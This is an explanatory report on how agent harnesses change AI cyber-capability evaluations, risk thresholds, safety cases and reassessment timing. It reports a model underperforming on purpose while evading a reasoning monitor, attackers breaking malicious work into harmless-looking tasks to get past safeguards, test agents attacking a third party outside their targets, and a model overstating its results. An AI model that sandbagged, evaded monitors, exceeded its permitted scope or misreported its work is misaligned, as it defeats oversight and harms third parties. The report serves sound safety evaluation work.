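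A model might also fail deliberately. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both did. When OpenAI also told them to hide it, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance if Astra attempted it. These experiments showed no sign that Astra does so without instructions. Still, a model can fail deliberately much more easily than it can fake a working exploit for a hardened browser, which is another reason to trust successes more than failures.

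Google DeepMind builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds" below the critical level. These are meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. The company can raise an alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it makes the margin depend on the same judgement whose errors it is meant to protect against.

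### The harness as an assumption in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues showed how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. The paper is an early attempt, written when such an argument was still plausible for the best models.

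The argument has four steps:

1. Identify the ways in which the model could contribute to serious cyber harm.
2. For each one, choose proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could cause that harm.
3. Define the settings in which to test the model on those tasks.
4. Show that the model fails them.

The harness becomes relevant in step 3. The results in step 4 support the main claim only if the test setting draws out at least as much capability as a real attacker could. If that assumption is false, the conclusion can be wrong even if the rest of the argument is sound.

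The harness also affects step 2. Suppose the developer picks a 32-step intrusion as a proxy task, and the model fails because it loses track after step 15. A harness with better memory might remove that obstacle, but it wouldn't help if the model failed at a step that needs an original idea. Testing each step as a separate task would show whether the model can do it, and so whether a harness could supply the missing ability.

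A developer can make the assumption easier to check by stating it as a prediction, such as "no harness that a team of five can build in a month will raise the score above 40%". It can then pay outside teams to try to disprove the prediction. If several fail, the assumption becomes more credible, although they may all have missed the same idea.

The argument has to change for models that have crossed a threshold. Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level, it requires a safety case showing that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. That case also has to account for the harness. According to OpenAI, a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread across sessions, accounts and tools, into a harmful whole. A harness can do this automatically, and a test of safeguards that sends the model one openly harmful request at a time would miss it.

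### What attackers have built

Public reports give some idea of the harnesses real attackers use. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The attacker's main addition to the general-purpose agent was a file of standing instructions.

Three months later, Anthropic reported a more elaborate campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had built their own framework around Claude Code and connected it mostly to existing open-source security tools. The framework divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The model sometimes overstated its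 results, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so people had to check its output.

Neither harness required a major engineering effort. The criminal's set-up was barely customized, and the state-backed group relied heavily on software that anyone can download. Developers who test with a good general-purpose agent, common security tools and a simple coordination layer are therefore at least testing the right kind of harness. But both attacks used models that are now more than a year old, and attackers today have better models to help them write harnesses.

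The state-backed campaign also shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. People still made several important decisions, so the campaign wouldn't have met OpenAI's "without human intervention" condition. But the attackers clearly received uplift, which is what Google DeepMind's level measures.

These reports cover only attackers whom a developer caught on its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no such record and can use any harness unmonitored. The known cases are therefore a minimum for what attackers have built.

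A harness can cause a real attack that nobody intended. OpenAI reports that agents taking the ExploitGym test, which were supposed to attack only the test's targets, compromised the systems of a third party, Hugging Face. OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented this, which implies that the test ran without them. Evaluators who remove safeguards to get a fair measurement also have to make sure the agent can't reach systems outside the test.

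### Three ways to judge a capability

People who agree on all these results can still disagree about what a threshold should measure.

One position is to *judge the model*. A developer controls the weights and who can access them but has little control over the harnesses other people write, so it makes sense to attach safeguards to the model. Google DeepMind links its critical levels to the security of the weights, since anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards. A test of the model in a fixed, simple harness is also easy to repeat, and its results are easy to compare across model generations.

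Another position is to *judge the whole system*, as Booz Allen urges. Defenders face the model and harness together, and the firm's result with Sonnet suggests that ranking models alone can be badly misleading. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about AI that speeds up AI research. It expects the speedup to come from models integrated into workflows, and concludes that stolen weights would then be worth less. If the same were true of hacking, developers could spend less on protecting weights but would have to spend more on protecting harnesses. However, Astra's success in the standard Codex harness suggests that weights alone are already worth a great deal to a thief.

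A third position is to *judge by attacker*, which means judging the model with the best harness that a particular class of attacker could build. If that class can spend engineering effort *e* and inference budget *B*, the relevant score is

max {*S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*, *b*) : *E*(*h*) ≤ *e* and *b* ≤ *B*}

This limits the search for the best harness, which would otherwise be endless. It also fits the EU code's rule on matching attackers and the Frontier Model Forum's advice that threat scenarios specify the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. The difficulty is choosing *e* and *B*, because a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to assume unskilled attackers.

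The open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw when it was run in Provos's workflow. A test in a bare loop might have missed this ability, even though the workflow's framework is open source. Judging the whole system is hardly possible, because the developer releases only the model and other people supply the rest. Judging by attacker works better, but the attackers have to include everyone who might download the weights for years to come, and they can fine-tune the model as well as choose the harness. The developer should therefore assume a high *e* and *B* and no refusals.

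Safeguards can make a product less risky than its underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Assessing only the model gives both products the same risk rating. That is right for deciding how well to guard the weights, but it overstates what an ordinary Fable user can do. Assessing the whole system gives the products different ratings, though the system an attacker builds around Fable will differ from any that Anthropic tested.

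In this case, judging by attacker means considering several attackers separately: an ordinary user who tries to get past Fable's safeguards, a criminal who takes over a vetted organisation's Mythos account, and a government that steals the weights. They differ in which version of the model they have, their budget and their ability to build harnesses, so each route can require different safeguards.

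A risk threshold is best based on what each type of attacker could do with the model, because this accounts for the harness without requiring developers to anticipate every possible one. The assessment for the most capable attacker should determine how securely the developer guards the weights. Simple tests of the model alone are still useful as an early warning, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof of safety.

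### When to reopen a decision

A decision that a model is below a threshold can become wrong even if the model never changes, because someone may build a better harness for it. Developers mostly schedule reassessments around new models. Google DeepMind fully assesses a model before its first public release, and does so again when a later version has meaningfully greater capabilities that could undermine the original justification. It also says that monitoring after release may lead it to update its assessments. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its deployed models every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable one. The regular reports give Anthropic a chance to catch improvements in other people's harnesses, but if someone publishes a much better harness just after a report, the next one is due at least three months later.

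The EU code's examples of reasons to update an assessment include access to additional tools, more inference compute, and changes in how people integrate the model into other systems.

A newly published harness can let less skilled attackers do what only experts could do before, so the developer should rerun a fixed set of tasks in each important new harness. With 40 tasks and five attempts at each, that takes 200 runs. At the AI Security Institute's average of $10 per run, the total is about $2,000, a very small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

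**Cheaper tokens.** If a developer knows how much each doubling of the budget adds to the score, it can calculate in advance when a fall in prices will use up the margin. For a margin of *M* percentage points and a gain of *β* points per doubling, the decision needs another look once prices have fallen by a factor of

2^(*M*/*β*)

With a margin of 10 points and a gain of 3 points per doubling, that factor is about 10. Developers should schedule a new assessment to finish before prices fall that far. A faster service has a similar effect on attacks that must finish before defenders notice them.

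A new tool can matter as much as a new model if it supplies the one thing the existing model lacked. In FuzzingBrain V2, tools that show an agent what happens inside a running program raised the number of hard bugs found from one to nine. A developer that had ruled out a capability because the model couldn't see why its attempts failed would have to retest the model once such tools became common.

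Changes in access, such as a leak of the weights, a reliable way around the safeguards or a wider release, bring into consideration attackers whom the original decision may have excluded. A real incident also does this if someone achieves more with the model than its developer thought possible, and that incident alone may be enough to rule the model in.

A decision that a model has reached a threshold is more durable, but it isn't entirely permanent. Astra's exploit worked against one browser release. If defenders use models like Astra to find and fix most of the bugs that such models can find, Astra may be unable to exploit next year's release. OpenAI could then reasonably ask whether the same safeguards are still necessary, but it would need strong evidence that the many critical systems organisations rarely update had also become more secure.

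A developer that reopens its decision on a model running on its own servers can strengthen monitoring, restrict access or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, it can warn defenders and hold back the next model, but it can't recall the copies people already have. An open-weight release therefore needs a margin large enough to cover changes in harnesses, tools and prices for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.
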